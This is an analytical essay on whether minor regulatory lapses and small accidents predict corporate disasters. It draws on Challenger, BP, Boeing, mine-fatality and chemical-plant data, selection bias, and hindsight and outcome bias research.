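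On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold. The forecast was about −1°C, and they lacked the data to say whether the seals would work below 12°C. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them and were unusually harsh in their challenges. The company's managers then left the call to confer, and when they returned they recommended launching. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected.

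After the disaster, two investigators with no engineering training compared temperature with damage across all the launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data but had never made this comparison.

According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan took up the case because she believed NASA had broken its safety rules. After reviewing an archive of more than 200,000 documents, she concluded that NASA's rules allowed the actions the official inquiry had called violations. She attributed the disaster to "mistake, not misconduct".

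This makes Challenger an odd precedent for the foreshadowing claim. If Vaughan is right, someone searching NASA's files for broken rules about the boosters would have found none, because staff had changed the standard openly and followed the proper procedure each time. The record may even show fewer problems as the danger grows. Sedlar and colleagues cite research showing that NASA's anomaly reports became less frequent before Challenger and again before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The researchers thought staff had stopped regarding some problems as worth reporting. A company that solves its problems would also report fewer of them, so the count alone is not much use. A better sign of danger is a problem that has been reclassified without being fixed. Insulating foam had come off in at least 30 missions before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia, and NASA had downgraded the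 problem only months earlier.

If the learning account is right, we would expect the early lapses to involve the same hazard and the same group of people as the disaster, and to have gone unpunished, since people learn from seeing that nothing bad happened. Most of the lapses in the corporate histories are on record because a regulator punished them, so the account fits Boeing's 2015 settlement and Purdue's first plea poorly.

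Even a disaster may not stop the process, though. *System Effects*, an account of the Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents, reports that the Columbia investigators traced both to how NASA worked as an organisation.

### Drift under cost pressure

Vaughan describes one group reinterpreting one problem, while the engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), describes pressures on everyday work more broadly. People have some freedom in how they do a task, but the firm fails if they spend too much, they cannot keep going if they work too hard, and there is an accident if they cut too many corners. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for easier ways of working, and both push everyday practice towards an accident, while safety campaigns push the other way.

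Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate departments were each trying to save money when making decisions about things such as passenger numbers, schedules and docking. None of them could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's, and eventually a single mistake was enough to sink the ship.

Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this drift into failure and considers it a large part of the risk that remains in very safe industries such as aviation. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, discuss the theory that accidents follow a period of growing but "essentially unrecognised" risk. If the people involved do not recognise the risk, an outsider is unlikely to recognise it from a few penalty notices. It is also hard to test whether a company is drifting, since firms that never have an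 accident adapt their working practices too. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen expected, which suggests his idea is coherent but is not evidence about real companies.

PG&E's power line is the best example of drift in the corporate histories. The company cut its inspections in stages from 1995 and did not reverse the cuts after a small fire on the same line in 2008. We have better evidence for the cuts than for what people thought about them, so we cannot tell whether anyone reasoned that climbing the towers was unnecessary because nothing had gone wrong. PG&E's guilty plea also makes the case a less clear example, because the company accepted that it had known of a substantial risk and ignored it, whereas in Vaughan's account of Challenger the people involved sincerely thought the risk was acceptable.

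Writers sometimes apply the idea of normalised deviance too broadly. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, lists Deepwater Horizon as an example alongside Challenger. But many of the crucial decisions at Macondo, the well the rig was drilling, were made within a couple of weeks in response to that particular well. BP's team had not been making the same choices for years and getting away with them.

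*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of normalized deviance to the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers judged each change to the MCAS software acceptable and ended up with a dangerous system. This looks like drift, but Boeing expanded MCAS before any airline had flown the MAX, so its engineers, unlike NASA's, had no run of uneventful flights to reassure them. The closest parallel comes from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Boeing argued to regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX version differed in important ways.

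### What the review of 33 studies can show

The review by Sedlar and colleagues supports much less than Barkett and colleagues claim when they cite it as consistent evidence, in every industry examined, of the pressures that make deviance normal. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and found 147 papers. They excluded those that were not about safety in high-risk industries, did not use the concept, or discussed only the shuttle disasters, and some whose full text they could not get. Of the remaining 33, 14 were about health care and most of the others were about energy, chemicals and transport.

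One of the researchers then collected the passages about normalisation and sorted them into themes, which the team refined. The themes included pressure to produce, leadership, culture and a lack of bad consequences. The researchers combined these into a diagram of a self-sustaining cycle, which they call "preliminary and untested". Most of the papers were conceptual articles, accident reports or case studies. The researchers counted 21 papers that used secondary data and 13 that did not, a total of 34, so one of these figures must be wrong.

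The review shows that people in many industries recognise the pattern, and some of its examples are convincing. In one, clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken from an anaesthetic, to free the operating room sooner. In another, train drivers on some journeys routinely pass one cautionary signal after another, so the signals mean less to them.

But the researchers kept only papers that used the concept of normalisation, so it is no surprise that they found it in every industry. These papers cannot show how often a tolerated shortcut ends in disaster. According to one of them, shortcuts rarely cause serious process safety problems. Nor can they show whether normalisation explains an accident better than a budget cut or deliberate rule-breaking does, because the sample excluded studies that gave those explanations without mentioning normalisation.

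### Breaking the rules when it pays

Vaughan calls the calculating manager an "amoral calculator", a term she takes from earlier research. Such a manager breaks a rule if

B > p × F

where B is what the firm gains by breaking it, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the cost if that happens. If companies behave this way, lapses should appear in any department where the gain is large compared with the expected penalty, and should become rarer when fines or inspections increase. The people responsible should know that they are breaking a rule, and should usually try to hide it.

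A small lapse is only slight evidence of what a company would do when the stakes are much higher. Suppose a company skips a $50,000 inspection when doing so carries a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so skipping the inspection gains the company $30,000 on average. We can infer that it will break a rule for that amount, but not what it would do if the penalty were several billion dollars. Predicting that would require working out the gain and the expected penalty for the larger decision. The lapse is useful mainly as a hint that the company makes such calculations, though a careless company might have skipped the same inspection without calculating anything.

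Vaughan rejected this explanation for Challenger partly because she found no broken rules and no sign that anyone had knowingly accepted a disaster. All but one of the booster company's engineers left the telephone conference expecting more damage to the seals, but not a catastrophe. She thinks the schedule influenced what seemed reasonable to people before they consciously weighed anything. People seldom write down such calculations, but NASA's files were unusually full, so her failure to find any there is some evidence that none were made.

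Vaughan accepts that calculation happens elsewhere. Executives in a famous American price-fixing case admitted they had known it was illegal. In her account of the Ford Pinto case, an internal memo compared the cost of redesigning the car with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 each, and production went ahead. But a criminologist who studied the case told her that Ford's staff may have regarded this as ordinary good business, even after making the comparison. She also cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. Public bodies do not make profits, so calculation may be more common in companies.

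Volkswagen's diesel fraud fits the calculation account best. The engineers' objections and the warning not to get caught show that people knew the software was wrong, and people who think a practice is normal have little reason to hide it. Staff did not estimate the possible fines until 2014, so the estimate shows managers weighing whether to keep the secret, not whether to start cheating.

Purdue also fits well, because it kept visiting doctors it had reason to suspect while its sales were falling. But a small lapse did not foreshadow the later conduct at either company, because Volkswagen's first case was more than thirty years old and Purdue's was a serious fraud.

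### No connection

The remaining possibility is that small lapses happen where no senior manager is watching, while different people, under much closer scrutiny, make the decisions that lead to disasters. If so, the number of lapses should depend mostly on how large a company is and how often inspectors visit, and the lapses should have little in common with any later disaster.

Rasmussen argues that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. When civil servants want to strike without stopping work, they follow every rule exactly. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everybody normally did.

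Volkswagen's 1974 case and most of the cases in Boeing's 2015 settlement probably belong here. Those Boeing cases involved different people and different work than MCAS did.

But the account assumes that somebody senior recognises a costly decision when it comes up, and often nobody did. BP's team for the Macondo well decided against the extra centralizers, and there is little evidence that anyone at Boeing treated the single sensor as an important choice between safety and cost. If middle managers make such decisions as part of their normal work, the habits that produce small lapses may affect these decisions too. Senior attention does not always help either, since the Challenger launch went ahead after many layers of review.

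Problems with the independence of Boeing's certification unit are the main exception among the 2015 cases. They lasted from before the settlement until after the crashes, which suggests a common cause.

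## How many firms with similar lapses had no disaster?

Boeing, BP, PG&E, Purdue, Volkswagen and Facebook have well-documented histories because something went badly wrong at each. Hardly anybody examines the files of companies where nothing went wrong, so we cannot learn from these histories alone how many other firms had similar lapses.

Researchers call this selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the thing they want to explain happened there. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explains why it misleads in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). A researcher who studies only two fast-growing countries and finds that they share a trait can't conclude that the trait caused their growth, because slow-growing countries may have it too.

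Geddes tested this on an existing theory. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments kept tight control over workers, and argued that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where they were illegal or fully government-controlled, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression of labour accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The scores were her own judgements, and she left out other influences on growth, so she did not claim to have refuted the theory. In the published version of the article, she retested three well-known studies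 on fairer samples and each time reached a different conclusion from the original.

The East Asian result also shows that people can select on the outcome without meaning to. Picking countries from East Asia has much the same effect as picking them for fast growth, because the region grew unusually fast. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* has a similar problem. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because each left exceptionally good records, of a kind that "intact organizations withhold". But those records are so good because there was a disaster. The researchers accept that their cases show how organisations drift, "not how often they end in failure".

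Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, makes the same point about business success. Krakovsky (2004) reports his joke that all successful executives brush their teeth. Denrell also points out that firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious ones get average results, so anyone who studies only the winners will conclude that taking risks leads to success.

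BP has been an example of both corporate success and disaster. ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010) reports that BP's shares reached a record high in 1999 and that British admirers called its chief executive, John Browne, the "Sun King". He had cut jobs and costs deeply after a series of mergers, saving $2 billion from one of them. After the Texas City explosion, accounts of what was wrong with the company included these same cuts.

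The history of a single firm can still show how one event led to another. For example, a wrong entry in PG&E's pipeline records helped hide a bad weld. But one firm's history cannot show how often such entries lead to explosions. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, discusses both the problem and the ways critics overstate it. It also explains why the bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise.

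### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, ten of 200 firms in a dangerous industry have a disaster. Investigators go through the files of those ten and find earlier lapses at nine.

Of the 190 firms without a disaster, 133 also have lapses in the version of the industry where lapses are common, but only 19 do in the version where they are rare.

| | Lapses common | Lapses rare |
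|---|---|---|
| Firms with a disaster that had lapses | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Firms without a disaster that had lapses | 133 of 190 | 19 of 190 |
| Chance of disaster for any firm | 5% | 5% |
| Chance for a firm with lapses | 9 of 142, or 6% | 9 of 28, or 32% |
| Chance for a firm without lapses | 1 of 58, or 1.7% | 1 of 172, or 0.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 9 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common lapses are among the firms that had a disaster than among the others:

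Likelihood ratio = (share of disaster firms with lapses) ÷ (share of other firms with lapses)

Firms that had a disaster are 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely to have had lapses as other firms if lapses are common, and 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, times as likely if they are rare. Multiplying the overall odds of a disaster by this ratio gives the odds for a firm with lapses. The overall odds are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, so a ratio of 9 raises them to 9 to 19, which is 9 chances in 28.

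Investigators who study only the disasters see just the top row of the table, where nine out of ten firms had warning signs in both versions. Whether that alarming figure shows a link between warning signs and disaster depends on how common the signs were among the 190 firms that had no disaster.

A clean record can be more informative than a bad one. If lapses are common, finding one at a firm might raise its estimated chance of disaster only from 5 to 6 per cent, while finding none would cut it to under 2 per cent. But a firm may have a clean record only because inspectors rarely visit.

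Even if lapses are rare, 19 of the 28 firms that have them never have a disaster. A 5 per cent chance of disaster is also high for most industries. If only one firm in 2,000 had a disaster, a lapse with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a firm's chance of disaster about ninefold, but still to less than half a per cent.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a lapse. If any late document or small fine counts, nearly every large firm has one and the ratio falls towards 1. Repeated failure to fix the same fault is probably rarer among safe firms, so it might be a better warning sign, but some firms that go on to have disasters would not show it.

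### BP and its rivals

Some of the missing figures are available for BP. ProPublica compiled federal data on workplace safety violations, refinery fines and oil spills for several companies. The last column below shows the number of spills divided by the amount of oil each company produced in the Gulf of Mexico.

| Company | Safety violations, 1990 to mid-2009 | Refinery fines since 2000 | Gulf spills over 50 barrels, 2000–2009 | Gulf spills per billion barrels produced |
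|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 518 | $108.9 million | 23 | 26 |
| Chevron | 240 | $0.17 million | 19 | 32 |
| ConocoPhillips | 193 | $0.20 million | Not listed | – |
| Exxon | 108 | $0.36 million | Not listed | – |
| Shell | 217 | $0.31 million | 21 | 16 |

All five companies had more than a hundred safety violations, so having violations did not set BP apart. Its total may have, since it was more than twice that of any rival, but the totals are not adjusted for the size of each company or the danger of its work.

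BP's refinery fines totaled $108.9 million, about 300 times Exxon's, the next highest total. BP's figure almost certainly includes the $87 million fine of 2009, which came from a follow-up inspection after the Texas City explosion. Without that fine, BP's total would be about $22 million, roughly 60 times Exxon's, and much of that was probably for the explosion itself. Most of the gap is therefore a result of the disaster, and nobody could have used it to predict one.

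The count of violations has a similar flaw. It runs to mid-2009, four years after the Texas City explosion, which gave inspectors reason to look harder at BP. A fairer comparison would stop in early 2005 and divide each company's violations by its inspections or by the hours its staff worked.

Jordan Barab, a senior official at the workplace safety agency, told ProPublica that inspectors kept finding the same problems at BP, which he took as a sign of a systematic fault. This repetition is a better reason to worry about BP than the totals.

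Between 2000 and May 2010, BP had 364 large spills of oil, chemicals or waste in Alaska, compared with 107 for ConocoPhillips, its only large rival there. BP produced nearly twice as much oil, however, so it had about 1.8 times as many spills per barrel. The difference is moderate, but it occurred in the state where BP's pipelines failed in 2006, although spills after that failure should not really count as warnings of it.

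BP had more spills than Shell in the Gulf of Mexico while producing less oil, but of the eleven companies ProPublica listed there, only Shell had fewer spills per barrel produced than BP. BP ranked fifth best by the volume of oil spilled per barrel produced. Dividing by output probably makes companies like BP and Shell look better, since their deepwater wells tend to be very productive. Spill counts also leave out near disasters. In 2005 BP's new Thunder Horse platform nearly sank because engineers had installed valves backwards. To judge how much that incident sets BP apart, one would need to know how often other companies' platforms had nearly sunk.

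These figures suggest that BP's record stood out most in its Alaskan oilfields and perhaps its refineries, where it had its earlier disasters, and least in the Gulf, where the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

Jeanne Pascal, the EPA lawyer who dealt with BP for twelve years, had handled at least 600 cases before she took on BP in 1998, and most of those companies had settled quickly and in good faith. BP's first conviction in Alaska did not strike her as unusual, since offences were what brought companies to her. But she was struck that 35 to 40 whistleblowers came forward about BP, compared with "one or two, maybe three" in other cases.

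That is a rough likelihood ratio from someone who had seen hundreds of offenders. It is more convincing than the list of BP's fines because it includes the firms that gave her no further trouble. But she gave it, like the rest of her account, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and BP may simply have had more workers or a more active union than the other companies.

### Carmakers and an abandoned well

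Volkswagen's 1974 penalty should also be compared with other firms' records. The EPA caught carmakers in the 1970s, makers of heavy diesel engines in 1998 and more carmakers after 2015. To judge whether the 1974 penalty was a warning, we would need to know how many of the firms caught in the 1970s cheated again and how many did not, and how many of the firms not caught then cheated later and how many did not.

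Firms that seem never to have cheated are hard to count, because some may have cheated without anyone noticing. Until the EPA exposed Volkswagen's diesel software in 2015, any such count would have classed the company as reformed.

ExxonMobil is a weak example of a firm that had small lapses but no disaster. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled a huge quantity of oil in Alaska in 1989, which was a disaster in itself. In 2006 the company made what looks like a safe choice when it gave up on Blackbeard, an expensive well in the Gulf of Mexico, before finishing it, but it may have become more careful because of the spill. Choosing this case because it ended well would also bias the sample, just as choosing firms because they had disasters does.

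ExxonMobil's record on smaller lapses is also inconclusive. Exxon had the fewest safety violations of the five oil companies, which fits the idea that small lapses foreshadow big decisions, but it had the highest refinery fines of the four companies other than BP. There are probably many more wells like Blackbeard, because drilling companies often stop early and nobody holds an inquiry into a well that did not blow out.

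### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have argued for decades over whether small accidents predict large ones. The argument began with a theory Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. After analysing about 50,000 accidents, he concluded that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People draw this as a triangle, with the many harmless accidents at the bottom. Many managers took it to mean that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones would also prevent the large ones.

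Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018) summarise the criticism in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued that fatal accidents often happen without earlier warning, and that reducing minor injuries does not reduce severe ones in proportion. Some studies have found the same causes behind minor and severe accidents, while others have found different ones.

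Manuele objected even more strongly to another of Heinrich's ratios, that unsafe acts by people cause 88 per cent of accidents. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he thought it had harmed the profession by leading managers to correct workers instead of the system they worked in.

Even if Heinrich's ratio is right, it only weakly supports the foreshadowing claim. It implies that 329 of every 330 accidents cause no major injury. The ratio may also hold across an industry without helping anyone pick out the dangerous firms. If every factory had the same risk, chance would determine which ones had major injuries each year, and the industry's totals could still fit the ratio.

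### Deaths in American mines

To learn whether small accidents at a site predict a death there, researchers have to follow individual sites over time, including those where nothing happens. Yorio and Moore did this for 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They added the mines that had reported no incidents in a given year, which the government's accident database omits. Of the yearly mine records, 668 include at least one worker's death, and these come from 574 mines, about 2 per cent of the total.

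The researchers then estimated how far each type of incident in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Their fullest model was:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁D + b₂L + b₃R + b₄N + c × log(H)

Here p is the chance of a death this year and H is the hours worked at the mine. The other letters are counts from last year, where D is permanently disabling injuries, L is injuries that led to lost working days, R is other reportable injuries, and N is reportable events in which nobody was hurt, which the researchers call near misses. The model gives an odds ratio for each type, which is the factor by which one more incident multiplies the odds of a death. Because deaths are rare, it multiplies the chance by almost the same factor.

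| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Rate before a year with a death | Rate before a year without one | Odds ratio for one more, on its own | Odds ratio allowing for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days | 99,643 | 3.62 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.44 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
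| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

(The rates are incidents per 200,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people.)

Large mines have more injuries of every kind and more deaths because more people work there. When each type of incident is considered on its own, this explains most of its apparent link to deaths. Once the model allows for hours worked, the two most common types of injury have almost no predictive value, and their odds ratios are not statistically different from 1. Disabling injuries and near misses still predict deaths.

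The effect is small in absolute terms. A mine had very roughly a 3 in 1,000 chance of a death in a given year, and a disabling injury would raise that chance to about 4 in 1,000.

Grouping mines by total working days lost to injuries gave a stronger result. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that had lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that had lost none. Mines that had lost 16 days or fewer did not differ from those that had lost none. The researchers chose this grouping after trying several, a practice that tends to make a pattern look neater than it is.

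Near misses are the hardest part of the study to interpret. Each additional near miss was associated with only 2 per cent higher odds of a death, yet the overall near-miss rate was nearly seven times higher before a year with a death than before a year without one. Both can be true because a single mine can have many near misses, each adding a little to the odds. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) estimates that, before allowing for hours worked, it would take about 83 near misses to match one disabling injury. That estimate seems to come from dividing one percentage increase in odds by the other, but odds ratios multiply, so the figure should be about 25.

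Mines have to report only certain dangerous events, so these near misses were not trivial. Moore and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the reported events without injuries were roof falls, and most of the rest were fires, dust explosions or failures of hoisting equipment. But roof falls caused only 9 per cent of the deaths, while vehicles and conveyors caused 29 per cent and machinery 19 per cent.

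A roof fall might predict a death under a truck because badly managed mines have more of both. A simpler explanation is that roofs fall only in underground mines, while most of the mines in the data produced stone, sand or gravel, usually from open pits. If underground mines are more dangerous in general, a roof fall would predict deaths partly because it shows that the mine is underground. The model allowed for hours worked but not for the type of mine, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

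Moore and colleagues take the results as support, with caveats, for Heinrich's triangle and for continued reporting of near misses. Continued reporting is reasonable, since people can learn a lot from a roof fall without using it to forecast deaths. The support for the triangle is weaker, because its middle disappeared when the model allowed for mine size and returned only when the researchers defined severity by lost days.

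The study also provides little evidence about disasters. Most years with deaths had only one, and the study counts a 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners the same as a fall that killed one man.

### Chemical plants and airlines

Chemical plants are a closer comparison to the disasters at BP. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched two sets of American government records from 1996 to 2000 for 1,086 plants and other sites that stored dangerous chemicals. One set gave the rate of everyday injuries and illnesses among workers. The other listed accidental chemical releases, including those that killed someone, caused at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment or forced people nearby to evacuate or stay indoors.

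Only 53 sites had an accident of this serious kind. Their everyday injury rate was 24 per cent lower than that of the other sites, whereas Heinrich's followers would expect it to be higher.

The explanation lies in the kinds of site in the data. Poultry processors had many injuries but kept relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants had few injuries and a great deal that could explode. The researchers therefore gave each site a hazard score:

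Total hazard = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ reporting threshold)

A site with one chemical at the threshold scores 0, and a site with one chemical at four times the threshold scores 2. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no statistically significant link between everyday injuries and major accidents. Sites with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a release that hurt people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

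With so few serious accidents, the study could have missed a modest effect. Elliott and colleagues described the evidence as "only weak" in 2008. Still, the result is consistent with what the Baker panel had found at BP's refineries, where managers had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that the risk of a major accident was under control. Elliott and colleagues also cite a plant at Longford, Australia, run by Exxon's subsidiary Esso, that had an otherwise excellent safety record before a catastrophic fire.

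Aviation has even more small errors and even fewer disasters. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) puts the risk on American commercial flights at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Yet Madsen says in a press release carried by Newswise that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of flights.

That second figure limits how much we can learn from one such error. Even if every flight that crashed had included one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.5, and it could not be higher. An investigator who looked only at crashes would then find an error every time, yet knowing that a crew had made some error would hardly change our estimate of the risk.

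Madsen and colleagues studied 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to see what they learned from, and found that they became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. The researchers were worried that airlines were ignoring less obvious near misses. They were not trying to predict crashes, and with so few crashes to count, it is hard to tell whether an airline with more incidents is more likely to have one.

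### Which small incidents are worth worrying about?

Minor injuries are a poor guide to major accidents at chemical plants, and to deaths in mines after adjusting for mine size. Most minor injuries come from handling materials, using hand tools or slipping, which seldom cause explosions. In the mining data, disabling injuries predict deaths better, probably because the two share more causes. Machinery and vehicles caused about 39 per cent of disabling injuries and almost half of deaths.

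Dangerous events without injuries, such as a roof fall or a fire, may also be useful warnings, though the evidence for them is less certain because underground and open mines differ. Their value probably depends on comparing similar sites. An inspector should learn more from a gas leak at one refinery if other refineries of the same size and age rarely have leaks.

None of these studies followed companies that missed a deadline, filed a false record or broke a promise to a regulator. Most of Boeing's thirteen cases were of that kind, as were Volkswagen's 1974 settlement and the sensors it was slow to report in 2001. Some of these lapses might be better warnings of disaster than minor injuries are, because they usually involve a manager's decision to leave a known problem alone rather than an accident. That is a guess, and testing it would mean counting late reports and broken promises at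 many similar firms, then tracking which of them had disasters.

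## How much does knowing the outcome change the judgement of earlier lapses?

Anyone who counted late reports and broken promises at many similar firms would also have to judge how serious each one was, which is hard to do fairly when you already know which firms had disasters. The histories of Boeing, BP and the others have the same problem, because anyone who reads about their old penalties now knows what happened next.

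Psychologists distinguish two ways that knowing the outcome distorts judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation that kills 8 per cent of patients, and the patient dies. Someone who later thinks the risk must have been about 30 per cent shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts the 8 per cent but thinks less of the doctor because the patient died shows outcome bias. In a corporate history, hindsight bias makes an old lapse look like a clearer warning than it was, and outcome bias makes it look like worse conduct than it was.

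### Guessing the odds after the event

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups did the same, but their account ended by stating which outcome had happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of them had false information.

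Among one set of students, those who read no ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. Students who read that the British had won gave them a 57 per cent chance, and students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 24 reported outcomes in all. Every outcome seemed more likely to the people who thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

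This was roughly a doubling of the odds. In the invented example of 200 firms, finding a common sort of lapse raised the odds of a disaster by a factor of only 1.3, so knowing the outcome could easily shift a judgement more than the lapse itself should. In the experiment, the odds also rose by the largest factor for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. That is worrying because disasters are unlikely, although the least likely outcome in the experiment started at 6 per cent, far above the yearly chance of a disaster at most firms.

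Fischhoff also asked the students to rate the relevance of each detail in the account on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave a rating of 5.8 to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. Similarly, readers probably find an old penalty notice more important once they know about the crash.

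Some of this could be sensible learning, because a British victory is evidence that the British were stronger than they looked. To address that objection, a second experiment asked eighty students to read accounts with endings and answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In one case, about a woman in therapy, four groups each read a different outcome, and their estimates for those outcomes added up to 153 per cent. The total should have been about 100, because all four groups were trying to reconstruct the same uninformed guess. In a third experiment, students who knew an ending overestimated, by a similar margin, how likely it would have seemed to students who did not.

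People also misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Honest witnesses to a disaster can likewise remember being more worried beforehand than they were. This is a reason for caution about interviews given afterward, such as those the FAA officials gave Laris about Boeing, or Jeanne Pascal's recollections of BP.

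### Has the effect held up?

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong reran the second experiment with 890 people. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, a medium-sized effect by the usual standards of psychology.

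But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists two failed replications alongside this successful one. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a Brazilian study of 431 people, found no significant difference, and pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. The other, from 2024, has a very similar title and nearly the same wording in its results, so the two may report the same data.

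Hindsight bias also has separate parts that don't always change in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards what had happened, as in the Nixon study, but they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards than before. So some people who look back at a disaster may still find it surprising.

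### The same decision with a different ending

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated outcome bias by fixing the probabilities in advance. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students, told to judge the quality of the thinking, rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

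Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher. This probably understates the effect, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), another study from Feldman's group, avoided that problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People rated the decision higher when it succeeded than when it failed, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician made it. Even people who said that outcomes should not count were apparently influenced by them, with a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations, although that estimate is imprecise.

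Outcome bias therefore looks larger and better established than hindsight bias. If that holds for companies, knowing about a disaster may do more to convince readers that an earlier lapse was disgraceful than that it predicted the disaster.

Professionals make the same mistake when they review real work. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The reviewers were more likely to call the care appropriate when the harm was temporary. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's medical blog, summarises a similar 2019 study by Banham-Hall and Stevens. Clinicians rated the care of a patient with a headache as poor if he died and adequate if he recovered, but the outcome made no difference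 in a case of chest pain. Senior clinicians were as prone to the bias as junior ones.

The experiment closest to the corporate cases is a 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and asked others whether a city that had not paid for it was negligent after a flood happened. Most of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of the second group thought the city was negligent. Like the second group, people conducting a legal inquiry into a company always know the outcome, which its managers did not know when they made their decisions.

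None of these experiments used corporate penalties, and most used short, invented or simplified accounts. An investigator with thousands of documents and a year to read them might judge the earlier lapses better than a student who has read one paragraph. But the investigator also knows the outcome much more vividly, and may have met the families of the dead.

### Working backwards from the wreck

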